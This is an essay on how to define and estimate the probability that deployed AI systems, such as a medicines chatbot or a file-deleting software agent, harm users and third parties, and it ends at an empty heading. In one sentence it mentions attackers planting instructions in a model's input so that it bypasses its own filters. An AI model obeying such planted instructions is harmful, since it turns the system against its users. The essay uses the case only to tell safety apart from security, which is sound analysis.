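# Defining and measuring the probability that deployed AI systems harm users and third parties

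## Security as a low probability of damage

People are secure against an AI system when it is unlikely to damage things they value, such as their health, money, privacy or liberty. Political scientists developed this sense of "security" for states that feared attack by other states, but it applies with little change to a person who uses a chatbot or crosses the road in front of a driverless car. The definition is useful for assessing AI systems because assessors can try to estimate a probability from tests before release, studies of what people do with a system's answers, and records of injuries and losses after release. But the estimate means little until assessors specify which kinds of damage count, and to which people.

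Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot that answers questions about medicines whether he can add ibuprofen for his back. The chatbot tells him he can, although the combination makes serious bleeding more likely. The same evening, a woman asks it how much paracetamol to give her three-year-old, and it gives her the adult dose. What would it mean to say that the man and the child are secure?

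The man and the woman are *users*, people who interact with the system or on whose instruction it acts. The child is a *third party*, someone the system affects without using it. Both answers are *harmful behaviour*, which covers any output or action that could lead to harm, whether or not it does. The woman may read the box and see that the chatbot was wrong. If she doesn't, and the child's liver is damaged, that is *harm*, which means damage to a specified value, here the child's health, that the system caused or contributed to. The words "contributed to" are needed because the woman measured out the dose.

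*Severity* is how bad a harm is on a stated scale. *Definitions and Terminology*, a glossary chapter, defines it as the amount of harm in agreed units, such as deaths, severe injuries and minor injuries. *Exposure* is the amount of use or contact over which harms are counted, such as conversations about medicines or years of use per person. The *harm rate* is the number of harms divided by exposure.

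### From absent threats to unlikely damage

Someone can trust a chatbot that has not yet harmed anyone and still not be secure, because the lack of harm may be luck. Arnold Wolfers (1952), in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, distinguished between being secure and feeling secure in the case of states. He complained that politicians could apply the label "national security" to whatever policy they favoured, and he tried to give the phrase a clearer meaning. Security, in an objective sense, measures "the absence of threats to acquired values", he wrote, and in a subjective sense it measures the absence of fear that someone will attack those values. For example, France demanded extra guarantees after the First World War because the French thought their position exceptionally dangerous, while other powers in the League of Nations suspected hysteria and wanted an objective evaluation.

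David Baldwin (1997), in *The concept of security*, reworded "absence of threats" as "a low probability of damage to acquired values". He found the older phrase ambiguous and wanted to include dangers such as earthquakes, which no enemy causes. A government can make an invasion less likely by deterring it. It can't make earthquakes less frequent, but a building code means that fewer houses collapse when one happens. Both policies provide security under Baldwin's definition, because both lower the probability of damage.

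A chatbot's developer can train it to give wrong doses less often. A drug maker can also print the child's dose in large type on the box. Like a building code, the label reduces harm without removing its source. It protects the child even if the chatbot makes as many errors as before, so an assessor who counted only wrong answers would miss its effect.

The word "acquired" restricts security to things people already have, so a chatbot that fails to cure the man's back has not made him less secure, while one that leads him to a stomach bleed has. Baldwin thought two questions were enough to define the concept: security for whom, and for which values. He added further specifications, such as cost and time period, for comparing policies. He wrote mainly about states but held that most of the analysis applies at any level, down to the individual.

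His account can include felt security by naming peace of mind as a value and counting fear as damage to it. Felt security and the probability of other damage still need separate measurements, because they can differ in either direction. The man on warfarin feels fine about advice that may put him in hospital, and another user may dread a system that almost never errs. A survey of how far users trust a chatbot is evidence of how safe they feel, but very little evidence of the risk of bleeding.

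Both authors treat security as a matter of degree, a view others have questioned. Baldwin cites an American general, Jacob Devers, who insisted that "if we are only half secure, we are not secure at all". The political theorist Barry Buzan worried that degrees raise unanswerable questions about how much security is enough. Baldwin replied that this is why security should be a matter of degree. Nobody can have absolute security, resources are scarce, and economists have long dealt with questions about how much of a good to buy.

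The degree of security may not be measurable. Wolfers thought that the chance of a future attack always remains a matter of "subjective evaluation and speculation", though hindsight sometimes shows who exaggerated. This is less of a problem for the chatbot than it was for France, because a particular war happens at most once, while thousands of people may ask the same system the warfarin question, and their cases can be used to estimate how often harm occurs. Wolfers's doubt still applies fully to harms so rare that nobody has yet seen one.

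### Where the engineers' definitions differ

Safety engineers have a related concept. The first edition of Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) publish for people who draft standards, defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". Newer standards tend to use "not tolerable" instead of "unacceptable". Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an entry in the Commission's online vocabulary, defines safety as freedom "from risk that is not tolerable", and a note to the entry says that what is not tolerable is to be defined case by case. Electropedia's *risk* (2013) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, a definition from the 1999 edition of Guide 51. The third edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), applies to people, property and the environment.

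*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) follows this tradition almost word for word in defining AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI".

Suppose users hold ten million conversations about medicines with the chatbot in a year, and its answers contribute to serious bleeding in 20 people. The harm rate is two per million conversations. An assessor using Baldwin's definition can calculate this rate but has no threshold for deciding whether it is low. Suppose also that one hospital tolerates five such cases per million conversations and another, with older patients, tolerates one. Under the engineers' definitions, a chatbot with a rate of two per million in both hospitals is safe in the first and unsafe in the second.

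This would not trouble Habli, who calls acceptability a social notion rather than a technical one. He asks to whom a risk is acceptable "and given what else", and wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to take part in the decision. There is also a practical reason to include acceptability in the definition. Someone has to decide whether the hospital switches the chatbot on, and to do that they need a limit to compare the probability with.

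The drawback is that two people who disagree about whether a system is "safe" may disagree about how often patients bleed or about how much bleeding is acceptable, and the word doesn't make clear which. Baldwin makes a related complaint about colleagues who define security as the protection of "vital interests" or "core values", because the definition then settles in advance how much security is worth against everything else. His own term, "low", also requires judgement, since anyone who declares the man on warfarin secure has picked a limit, whether or not they mention it. But his wording lets an assessor state the probability first and argue about the limit afterwards, which seems clearly better for measurement.

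The engineers' "risk" handles severity better than Baldwin's definition, which includes only a probability of damage. Under Baldwin's definition, a chatbot that gives one user in a thousand a day of nausea is as secure as one that kills one user in a thousand. The engineers' term distinguishes the two cases. *Definitions and Terminology* also gives a stricter definition of risk as the expected value of the severity of harm (each severity multiplied by its probability, then added up), which it traces to Abraham de Moivre in 1711. This gives a single figure, but someone must first decide how much nausea is as bad as a death. A simpler way to account for severity under Baldwin's definition is to report separate probabilities for death and nausea.

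### Security of persons and information security

In computing, "security" usually refers to the security of machines. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI security as a system's resilience against intentional attacks, which preserves its confidentiality, integrity and availability. This is *information security*, which protects a model, its data or the computers it runs on. Security of persons concerns the people a system could harm, whether they are users or third parties.

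Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security mainly by intent, with safety covering unintended failures and security covering deliberate exploitation. A language model that gives incorrect medical advice on which a user relies is a safety failure, while an attacker who plants instructions in a model's input so that it bypasses its own filters is exploiting a security weakness. Habli similarly classifies events as accidents when nobody intended the harm and as security events when somebody maliciously did.

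The distinction between safety and security helps in deciding whom to call, since faulty training data and a hostile intruder need different experts. It matters much less to the child, because an adult dose does the same damage to the liver whether it came from a gap in the training data or from a tampered source. Baldwin's definition covers both causes, as it covers both invasions and earthquakes. Break-ins are one of several causes of harm, so the probability of harm should include them. Lin and colleagues themselves describe how a security breach can lead to a safety failure, most plainly when a hijacked car crashes.

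Good information security does not guarantee a low probability of damage. A chatbot that no outsider can break into may still recommend ibuprofen to people on warfarin. Conversely, a thief could copy the model without harming any patient. The two kinds of security overlap most when the specified value is privacy, because a leak of a user's medical questions is itself damage to that value.

### Which harms count

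Bleeding and liver damage are harms by any definition, but people disagree about whether "safety" should cover less clear-cut outcomes. This disagreement affects which outcomes an assessor counts in the numerator.

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that the meaning of "safety" has widened. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual widening of harm-related concepts such as bullying. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. It later came to include milder acts, including unintended ones (vertical creep), and new settings such as offices and the internet (horizontal creep). Fearnley and Habli use safety science, which focuses on human health, property and the environment, as their baseline. They argue that AI safety has since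 expanded horizontally to systemic injustice and human extinction, and vertically to emotional wellbeing.

They decline to call this progress or regress. A wider concept encourages developers to examine more of a system's effects on people and to state which harms their safety arguments address. But they also report complaints that the field is taking on too much. The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the American workplace-safety agency also handling discrimination and the retention of laid-off staff. A loose concept can also let a company present general improvements in a model as safety improvements. They conclude by warning against both treating everything as a safety issue and sticking rigidly to the old list, and they ask people to state which conception they use.

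Habli's position has shifted slightly. The 2024 preprint of *On the Meaning of AI Safety* says that AI safety needs to be "both expansive and specific". The 2025 version omits that sentence but still treats discrimination and misinformation as serious, whether they fall under safety or the broader heading of responsible AI.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for a broad definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They reject two narrower views, one that limits the field to catastrophes from future systems and one that makes it a branch of safety engineering. Their definition still excludes many projects, such as those on who may legitimately hold power, justice for people already harmed, and using AI to help people flourish.

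Their best argument is that a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, the text it was trained on, so a boundary between "social" and "catastrophic" harms divides a single problem. Their practical argument is weaker. They compare a research community that ranks projects purely by expected harm reduction with communities that rank them under some restriction, and conclude that the first would probably reduce more harm. But this follows partly from defining the first community as one that ranks projects by expected harm reduction, and the complaint about overload gives reason to doubt that real funders and committees with a very broad remit would rank projects that well. They also answer the worry that work on catastrophic risks would lose out, saying that it would keep its priority wherever its expected harm reduction justified it.

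Both papers are mainly about the boundaries of a concept and a field, so an assessor can accept either without knowing what to count. Even if it is right to study hate speech and bomb-making instructions together, it may be wrong to add their harms into one figure. Baldwin saw the same problem with the security of states. If security covers threats to all acquired values, it becomes almost a synonym for welfare and no longer helps distinguish one goal from another.

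Suppose, again with invented figures, that per million conversations the chatbot causes two serious bleeds and 300 cases of a day's needless worry, the latter by raising false alarms about harmless combinations. Worry is a harm if peace of mind is among the specified values, and there are decent reasons to include it. But worry then makes up almost all of the 302 harms per million, so a repair that halved the bleeding would lower the total only to 301.

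## Specifying the people, the harm and the exposure

If the assessor reports bleeding and worry separately, a repair that halves the bleeding also halves the bleeding figure. But "two bleeds per million conversations" doesn't specify who is bleeding, how bad a bleed must be to count, or how many conversations one person has in a year. Baldwin lists such questions for the security policies of states: security for whom, for which values, how much, from what threats, by what means, at what cost and in what period.

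For most scientific purposes, he wants at least some indication of four of the seven answers: how much security, for which actors, for which of their values, and against which threats. Comparing policies also requires the other three, which are the means, the cost and the period. Assessors of AI systems usually compare options, even if only releasing a system and not releasing it, so they need all seven.

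The table below answers the seven questions for the medicines chatbot and for a second invented system, a bookkeeper's software agent (a program that carries out computer tasks by itself). The bookkeeper keeps the accounts of 40 small firms on one server, and every working day she has the agent free up disk space there. The agent can delete files. The firms are third parties because they have never used the agent and may not know it exists.

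| Question | Medicines chatbot | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| For whom? | Adults on warfarin who ask about other medicines | The 40 firms |
| Which values? | Health: no bleed that needs hospital treatment | Property: no accounts lost beyond recovery |
| How much? | A yearly probability below 1 in 10,000 per person | A yearly probability below 1 in 1,000 per firm |
| From what threats? | Wrong answers from any cause, including tampered sources | Mistaken deletions, and deletions that an intruder provokes |
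| By what means? | A list of dangerous drug pairs that a pharmacist maintains | A nightly backup, and a request for approval before each deletion |
| At what cost? | The pharmacist's time, and refusals of harmless questions | Storage, and the bookkeeper's time |
| In what period? | The first year after release | The first year of use |

The threats row is the hardest to complete. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that an advanced AI system is safe, borrows two terms from safety engineering. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. For example, the agent's permission to delete files is a hazard, and the deletion of a client's folder is a hazardous event, which does no lasting harm if last night's backup works. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear which hazardous events developers of the most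 advanced systems should look for. An assessor who lists only the causes that came to mind may therefore miss some, so it is safer to count the damage "from any cause" and use the list to identify fixes.

The specification should include the means of protection because the firms face different probabilities of harm from an agent with a nightly backup and the same agent without one. Baldwin insists that costs always matter, since resources spent on security can't be used for other goals. A chatbot that refused every question about medicines would give no wrong answers about them, but the man on warfarin would have to get his answer somewhere else, perhaps from a worse source.

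Baldwin notes that the best protection can depend on the period considered. A high fence, a fierce dog and a big gun may protect someone from the neighbours for now, but making friends with them may work better over the years. The pharmacist's list also depends on the period, because it works on the day of release but gets worse as new drugs reach the market, unless somebody updates it.

His list doesn't include exposure. A chatbot may answer a million messages in a morning, far more often than a state faces invasion, so an assessor has to add the event whose probability is being estimated and the amount of use over which it can happen.

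### Which event the probability refers to

This choice has legal consequences in Europe. The EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, bans some systems, imposes requirements on others and leaves the rest mostly unregulated, depending on their risk. Article 3(2), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk almost exactly as engineers do, as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Article 3 defines 68 terms, but not "harm" or "severity", and it gives no rule for combining severity with probability.

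*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that even "probability" is ambiguous, using the example of a forecast of a 40 percent chance of rain. The forecast may mean that it rained at some point on 40 percent of similar days, or that rain will fall during about 40 percent of the day's minutes, in which case some rain is almost certain. Similarly, the probability that one interaction with an AI system causes harm is usually low, but the probability that at least one interaction causes harm during the year is much higher, because it accumulates over people and time. The same system can therefore look low-risk or high-risk depending on which probability is used.

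The size of the difference is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the probability that a message gets a harmful reply. The probability that it doesn't is 1 − *p*, and the probability that *n* messages in a row all get harmless replies is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A user who sends *n* messages therefore has a probability of

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

of getting at least one harmful reply. Take an invented chatbot that gives one harmful reply per million messages and has a million users, each of whom sends ten messages a day, or 3,650 a year.

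| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| This message gets a harmful reply | 0.0001% |
| This user gets at least one harmful reply this year | about 0.36% |
| At least one of the million users gets one this year | practically 100% |

The middle row corresponds to about 3,640 people a year who receive a reply that could harm them. Fewer will come to harm, because some will ignore the reply or notice the mistake. All three rows are correct, but a reader who saw only one would form a very different opinion of the chatbot depending on which row it was.

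### What the formula assumes

Multiplying 1 − *p* by itself is right only if the messages are independent, meaning that a harmful reply to one doesn't change the probability of a harmful reply to the next. This is doubtful when the messages come from a single user. A man on warfarin may ask about ibuprofen and later about aspirin, and a chatbot that fails to account for the warfarin the first time will probably fail to do so again.

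When errors repeat like this, the same number of harmful replies reaches fewer people. The million users can expect a total of 3,650 harmful replies a year, however the errors are distributed. If no user ever got more than one, 3,650 people would get one. If each user's replies were either all harmful or all harmless, on average one person would get all 3,650. If errors were independent, 3,640 people would get at least one, which is very near the maximum. An assessor who assumes independence between messages will therefore hardly ever underestimate how many people get a harmful reply, but may badly underestimate how many one person gets.

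Dependence between people has a different effect, which the agent example shows more clearly. It changes how many people are harmed at once, even if each person's risk stays the same. If one run in 10,000 wipes the whole server and the backup, each firm has about a 2.5% probability of losing its accounts over 250 working days, and the expected loss is about one firm a year. But in about 97.5% of years no firm loses anything, and in the others all 40 lose everything. If the agent instead made separate errors on each firm's folder at the same rate, at least one firm would lose its accounts in about 63% of years, and a loss of all 40 would be next to impossible. Each firm's own risk is the same in both cases, but an insurer covering all 40 would want to know which case applied.

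### When a few people carry most of the risk

The chatbot calculation also used the same *p* for every user. Suppose instead that all the risk falls on 1% of users, perhaps those who take a drug that interacts badly with others. If the overall rate is still one harmful reply per million messages, these 10,000 people get one per 10,000 messages. Each of them has about a 31% chance of getting at least one harmful reply in the year, and about 3,060 of them would get one.

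The average yearly probability has fallen slightly, from 0.36% to 0.31%, because some people now get more than one harmful reply. But no user faces the average risk, since 99% of users face none and the other 1% face 31%. An assessor who looked only at the average would see a slight improvement and miss this concentration of risk. Baldwin allows "some, most, or all individuals" as an answer to the question of whose security is at stake, and here the probability for the 1% is a hundred times the average for all users.

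These figures are invented, but there is some evidence that real risk is uneven. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro health and money questions modelled on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented client profiles of low, medium and high vulnerability. The most vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another language model rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for one of these clients.

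The answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user. The same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients, with all three chatbots and on both subjects. Scores for clients of low vulnerability were the same as for the generic user or slightly higher.

In a second experiment, mentioning the client's circumstances in the question closed only part of this gap. The researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to each question, choosing either the facts professionals thought most relevant or those ordinary users said they would mention. Which of these two sets they used made no significant difference. With the extra facts, the scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating for a generic user.

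Kempermann and colleagues did not check the ratings against those of human experts, and they used only three profiles for each level of vulnerability on each theme. The rating model may also have given answers lower scores merely because the profile mentioned debts and illnesses. A score on a seven-point scale is not a probability, so the drop from 5 to 3 can't replace the hundredfold difference in the invented example. Still, the result is a good reason to estimate the risk to vulnerable groups separately. The researchers add that chatbots are cheap and always available, which probably makes them an important source of advice for people who struggle to get professional help. If so, the people at most risk per message may also send many messages.

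### Which kinds of damage count

In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) explain that safety engineers have concentrated on physical harm because it is visible, comparatively easy to measure and politically uncontroversial. For AI systems, they want to include psychological harm as well. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, which defines harm as "physical or psychological", followed much evidence that social media can contribute to depression and disordered eating. Fearnley and colleagues see similar dangers in chatbots that abuse or manipulate their users.

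A system can also cause psychological harm to people who never talk to it. The paper cites a study of Dora, an automated assistant that holds clinical consultations with patients by phone. If Dora takes all the easy cases, clinicians see only the difficult ones and may burn out sooner.

Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, which covers passing frustration as well as mental illness. They chose a low threshold because a requirement such as a diagnosis would miss much of what users go through. They answer the objection that this would make every annoying chatbot unsafe by saying that a system is unsafe only if the risk is unacceptable, and a risk of mild frustration may well be acceptable. This reply works when someone weighs severity before reaching a verdict, but not for a bare count, where two cases of severe depression would be lost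 among 300 of frustration, just as the two bleeds were lost among 300 cases of worry. An assessor can use the low threshold if they record the severity of every case.

They would leave out systemic harms, which damage whole communities or institutions, for example by eroding democratic norms. These harms are slow and indirect, and they depend on politics and culture as much as on the AI system, so current risk assessment methods can't estimate them. That is a sensible reason to leave them out of a harm rate, but the specification should mention the omission, or readers may take a low rate to mean that systemic harms are unlikely too.

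Financial harm seems simpler because it can be measured in money. The bookkeeper's clients can add up what they paid to reconstruct their accounts. It may be less clear whether the law counts such a loss. Article 3(49) of the AI Act, as given on the European Commission's page, lists what makes an incident "serious": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Article 3 doesn't define property, so lawyers could argue about whether deleting a ledger is serious harm to property or falls outside the list.

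Harm to rights is harder to measure than financial loss. When someone's medical questions leak, the harm may be a loss of control over their life or a fear of future misuse, neither of which leaves visible evidence. The European Commission stated in its impact assessment for the Act that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money. Gasiola and colleagues point out that courts do sometimes put a price on rights. In one case, an EU court awarded €400 to a man whose personal data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. But there is no standard award for harm to freedom of expression, and it would be odd to conclude that 250 such data transfers are as bad as an injury that costs €100,000.

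### Severity scales

Assessors who can't measure severity in one unit can still rank harms. Gasiola and colleagues recommend using an *ordinal* scale, which puts harms in order without measuring how far apart they are. Courts already do something similar when they decide that, in a particular case, data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposed method for analysing AI incidents, also uses only a ranking of severity, which it combines with how often each kind of harm affects each group.

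When severity levels are only ranks, multiplying them by the number of harms gives totals that depend on the numbers chosen as labels. If one chatbot causes ten mild harms (level 1) per million conversations and another causes three serious harms (level 3), the totals are 10 and 9, so the first seems slightly worse. Labeling the levels 1, 10 and 100 instead of 1, 2 and 3 would keep the same order of severity, but the totals would be 10 and 300, so the second would seem much worse.

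Scales that cover several kinds of harm also imply exchange rates between them. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to judge 24 risks on a scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic". "Substantial" harm meant 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million, which equates one casualty with about $1 million. "Catastrophic" harm meant, among other things, more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, which equates one death with about $100,000. Casualties may include the injured, in which case the two levels differ even more in the value they imply for a death.

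Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms listed at the same level may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. They add that experts may have focused on the kind of harm that was easiest to quantify. Their scale was probably good enough for sorting risks to whole societies, but it would be of little use for the medicines chatbot because it puts one death and 99 deaths at the same level.

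*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes finer steps, such as 0–10 deaths and 11–100 deaths, and allows separate scales for particular sectors or types of harm. Separate scales seem better for most assessors, because a hospital can then rank bleeds without deciding how many leaked records equal one bleed. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues defend wide bands, such as powers of ten, for both severity and likelihood where historical data is scarce. Wide bands at least keep the figures from looking more exact than the evidence.

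### Combining severity with probability

Gasiola and colleagues discuss several ways to combine the severity of harm with its probability. One is the expected value, which weights each severity by its probability. Another is *severity-first* assessment, which estimates probabilities only for systems whose potential harm is serious enough to pass a threshold. *Probability-first* assessment examines severity only where harm is likely enough.

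These rules can rank the same two systems differently. Suppose that in a year chatbot A gives one user in 100 two days of nausea, while chatbot B kills one user in a million. The assessor measures severity in days of healthy life lost and counts a death as 10,000 days. Per million users, A causes a loss of 20,000 days and B a loss of 10,000, so A has the higher expected harm. A severity-first assessor who ignores anything under 30 days excludes A and studies B. A probability-first assessor who ignores anything rarer than one in 1,000 excludes B and studies A. If B killed three users per million, its expected harm would rise to 30,000 days and exceed A's, but the probability-first assessor would still exclude it.

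Expected value uses the most information, but it needs a severity scale with meaningful distances between levels, which ordinal scales lack. It can also give a low figure for an extremely severe harm if that harm is improbable enough. The severity-first rule needs only a judgement about which harms are above the threshold, so it works with ordinal scales and with rights that have no price.

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implies an approach that puts severity first and also weighs the system's purpose and the burden of regulation. Their best evidence is that the Act prohibits some practices because of how severely they interfere with rights, without estimating probability. For example, it bans police from using live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, with some exceptions.

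A weakness of the severity-first rule is that its result can depend on how the assessor defines the event. The paper that sets out the rule notes that a single social media post may affect a user's mental health only slightly, while thousands may do considerable damage. An assessor who applied the rule to each post separately would drop them all, but one who applied it to a year of posts might keep them. The assessor therefore has to choose the event before applying the rule, and that choice may affect the result more than the rule does.

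### Risk hacking

Each of these choices lets a provider make its system look safer than it is, a practice Gasiola and colleagues call *risk hacking*. The provider of the chatbot with a million users can truthfully advertise that 99.9999% of its replies are harmless, without mentioning the 3,640 people who get a harmful one each year or the small group whose members each face a probability of 31%. It can measure severity in money, which gives most privacy violations a severity of zero. It can also collect very little data, because an estimate based only on observed frequency assigns a probability of zero to any harm that nobody has recorded.

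A provider can also lower its reported rate of harm by counting more messages as exposure. Suppose one message in 100 is about medicines, one in 10,000 of those receives a harmful reply, and no other message does. If the provider counts all messages instead of only those about medicines, the rate falls from one in 10,000 to one in a million.

Gasiola and colleagues argue from incentives and don't document a provider that has done this. The incentives are strong, however, because Article 6(3) lets providers of systems for uses the Act lists as high-risk escape that class if they judge that their system poses no significant risk of harm. An earlier negotiating text from the European Parliament, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, defined "significant risk" by severity, intensity, probability and duration, and by whether the risk could affect an individual, many people or a particular group.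 The final Article 3 contains no such definition. Parliament's definition would not have settled which event to use, but a provider could hardly have applied it while looking only at the average user.

Conversely, critics of a system can choose a figure that exaggerates its risk. If a million users each send 3,650 messages a year, they send 3.65 billion in total. Even if only one reply in a billion were harmful, the probability of at least one harmful reply would be about 97%. This probability depends on the number of users as much as on the quality of the replies, so quoting it alone could make any popular product sound dangerous.

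Gasiola and colleagues recommend that regulators require estimates under several interpretations of probability. This would help with the chatbot, since the figures per message and per user-year together are much harder to misread than either alone. But a provider that runs every calculation can still put the most flattering one in the headline. Assessors should therefore fix the specification before they see any results, and preferably someone other than the provider should choose it. A full specification states:

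- the people, and the vulnerable groups whose risk the assessor will report separately
- the kinds of damage that count, the mildest case that counts, and the kinds left out
- the event, the unit of exposure, how much of it one person has, and the period
- the threats covered and the safeguards in place
- the severity scale, and the rule for combining severity with probability

For the chatbot, the specified quantity might be the probability that an adult on warfarin who asks about medicines once a week has at least one bleed needing hospital treatment within a year of release, while the pharmacist's list is in use. Only bleeds to which an answer contributed would count, whatever caused the error in the answer. For the agent, it might be the probability that a firm permanently loses its accounts within a year in which the agent runs 250 times, with the nightly backup and the approval step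 switched on. The agent's specification should also cover how many firms are likely to lose their accounts at the same time, because a yearly figure of 2.5% per firm is consistent with both separate accidents and a single accident that wipes out the accounts of all 40.

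## Deciding what kind of probability is claimed

Suppose an assessor reports that each of the bookkeeper's 40 client firms has a 2.5% probability of losing its accounts within the year, and no firm loses any. Whether the assessor was wrong depends on what they meant by "probability". Philosophers have proposed many meanings, and three suit claims about AI systems: a long-run frequency, a propensity of the system in its setting, and a justified degree of belief.

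### Three readings of one figure

A *frequency* is the number of cases with some outcome divided by the total number of cases. If 2.5% was meant as the frequency for those 40 firms in that year, it was wrong, because the frequency was zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains why equating probability with a finite frequency like this one is awkward. A fair coin that landed heads nine times in ten tosses would have a 0.9 probability of heads, and a fair coin tossed only once would have a probability of either 0 or 1.

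Some frequentists, such as Richard von Mises, therefore used the *long-run frequency*, the value that the proportion would approach if the trials went on forever under the same conditions. One year without losses is only weak evidence against a long-run frequency of 2.5%, especially if a single accident would hit all 40 firms at once. No finite record can strictly refute a long-run frequency, because the proportion could still approach any value as the trials continued. But if 20% of firms lost their accounts each year for decades, it would be unreasonable to keep believing in a long-run frequency of 2.5%.

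A *propensity* is the tendency of a physical arrangement to produce an outcome. Charles Sanders Peirce compared a die's propensity to a person's habit. Karl Popper attributed the propensity to the whole set-up in which someone throws the die. Popper's version suits AI systems, because the agent's tendency to destroy accounts depends on its permissions, the approval step and the backup. If the bookkeeper switches off the backup, the propensity rises the same day, although the record of past losses hasn't changed. A stated propensity is wrong if many runs of the same arrangement produce losses at a clearly different rate, or if the assessor described an arrangement other than the one in use. Some philosophers also attribute propensities to single occasions, such as next Tuesday's run, but Donald Gillies objects that nobody can test such claims.

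A *degree of belief* is a person's confidence that something will happen. An assessor whose degree of belief that a firm will lose its accounts is 2.5% would consider £2.50 a fair price for a bet that pays £100 if it does. Degrees of belief can contradict each other. If the assessor gave one of the 40 firms a 2.5% probability of loss, but gave only 1% to a loss by at least one of the 40, a bookmaker could sell them the first bet for £2.50, buy the second for £1, and profit whatever happened. Consistent beliefs can still be absurd, so a *justified* degree of belief must also fit the evidence.

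A single outcome seldom shows that a degree of belief was unjustified. After American troops killed Osama bin Laden, Barack Obama said that it had been "a 55/45 situation" whether he was in the house, and finding him there didn't prove that 55% was the right figure. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) describes a test that uses many forecasts. Forecasts are *calibrated* if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecaster said 30%. A forecaster who fails this test loses credibility, but passing it isn't enough. If it rains every other day, someone who always says 50% is calibrated without knowing anything about tomorrow's weather. Dawid therefore also checks forecasts within subsets of days, such as Tuesdays that follow two days of rain.

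### The reference class problem

Suppose a million people use a chatbot for general conversation for a year, and its replies contribute to 200 of them injuring themselves. One of the users is an 82-year-old woman who has told the chatbot she is in crisis. The invented figures below give four values for her probability of such an injury in a year.

| Reference class | Size | Injured | Yearly rate |
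|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000,000 people | 200 | 0.02% |
| Users in crisis | 10,000 people | 150 | 1.5% |
| Users over 80 | 20,000 people | 1 | 0.005% |
| Her own earlier use | 4 years | 0 | 0% |

All four rates are correct, and the rate for users in crisis is 75 times the rate for all users. A traditional rule, from Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class with reliable data. Under this rule, the rate for users in crisis is a better choice than the rate for all users. But the rule doesn't settle the choice between users in crisis and users over 80, because neither class contains the other, and if only eight users belong to both, they are too few to give a reliable rate. Her own history is the narrowest class but contains very little information. Even if her risk had been 1.5% every year, she would have had a 94% chance of getting through four years unharmed, and she may not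 have been in crisis during those years.

Dawid describes a similar difficulty with a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. One can estimate his risk of failing from his results in other subjects or from other students' results in statistics. Both estimates are reasonable, but they usually differ because they use different information. Combining them is possible in principle but takes advanced mathematics. Adding ever more facts about Karl doesn't help, because the group of comparable people shrinks until only he is left.

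Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem, usually thought to affect only frequencies, also affects propensities and degrees of belief. For a propensity, the assessor must decide whether the arrangement is "the chatbot and a user" or "the chatbot and a user in crisis". For a degree of belief, the assessor must decide which rate to base it on. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) likewise concludes that switching from propensities to degrees of belief doesn't solve the problem, because the assessor still has to know which objective considerations should constrain the belief.

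The problem is less serious for someone making decisions about many people. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) considers two statistical models that both give correct averages for every class checked so far but disagree about many individuals. Suppose that for 20,000 of the chatbot's users, one model predicts a risk of 1.5% and the other 0.1%. The first implies about 300 injuries among them and the second about 20. If the provider counts 290, it can reject the second model's prediction and correct that model. Two models that have been tested and corrected in this way can't still disagree widely about a large share of users.

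This doesn't give the 82-year-old woman an individual probability, because we can measure only averages over large enough classes from data, as *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains. A calibrated risk score doesn't help much, because the people who share a score are just another class. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that a common way of interpreting such scores assumes a solution to the reference class problem without defending one.

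It is therefore safer to report the risk for "users in crisis" than "her risk". It is easy to mistake a group's risk for an individual's. Angelina Jolie, for example, wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid thinks the figure came from a genetics company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" for people with a mutation in either of two genes. The class should also suit the decision. The rate for all users may be enough to estimate how many injuries to expect, but someone designing the chatbot's response to people in crisis needs the rate for users in crisis.

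### Whether there is a fact to get right

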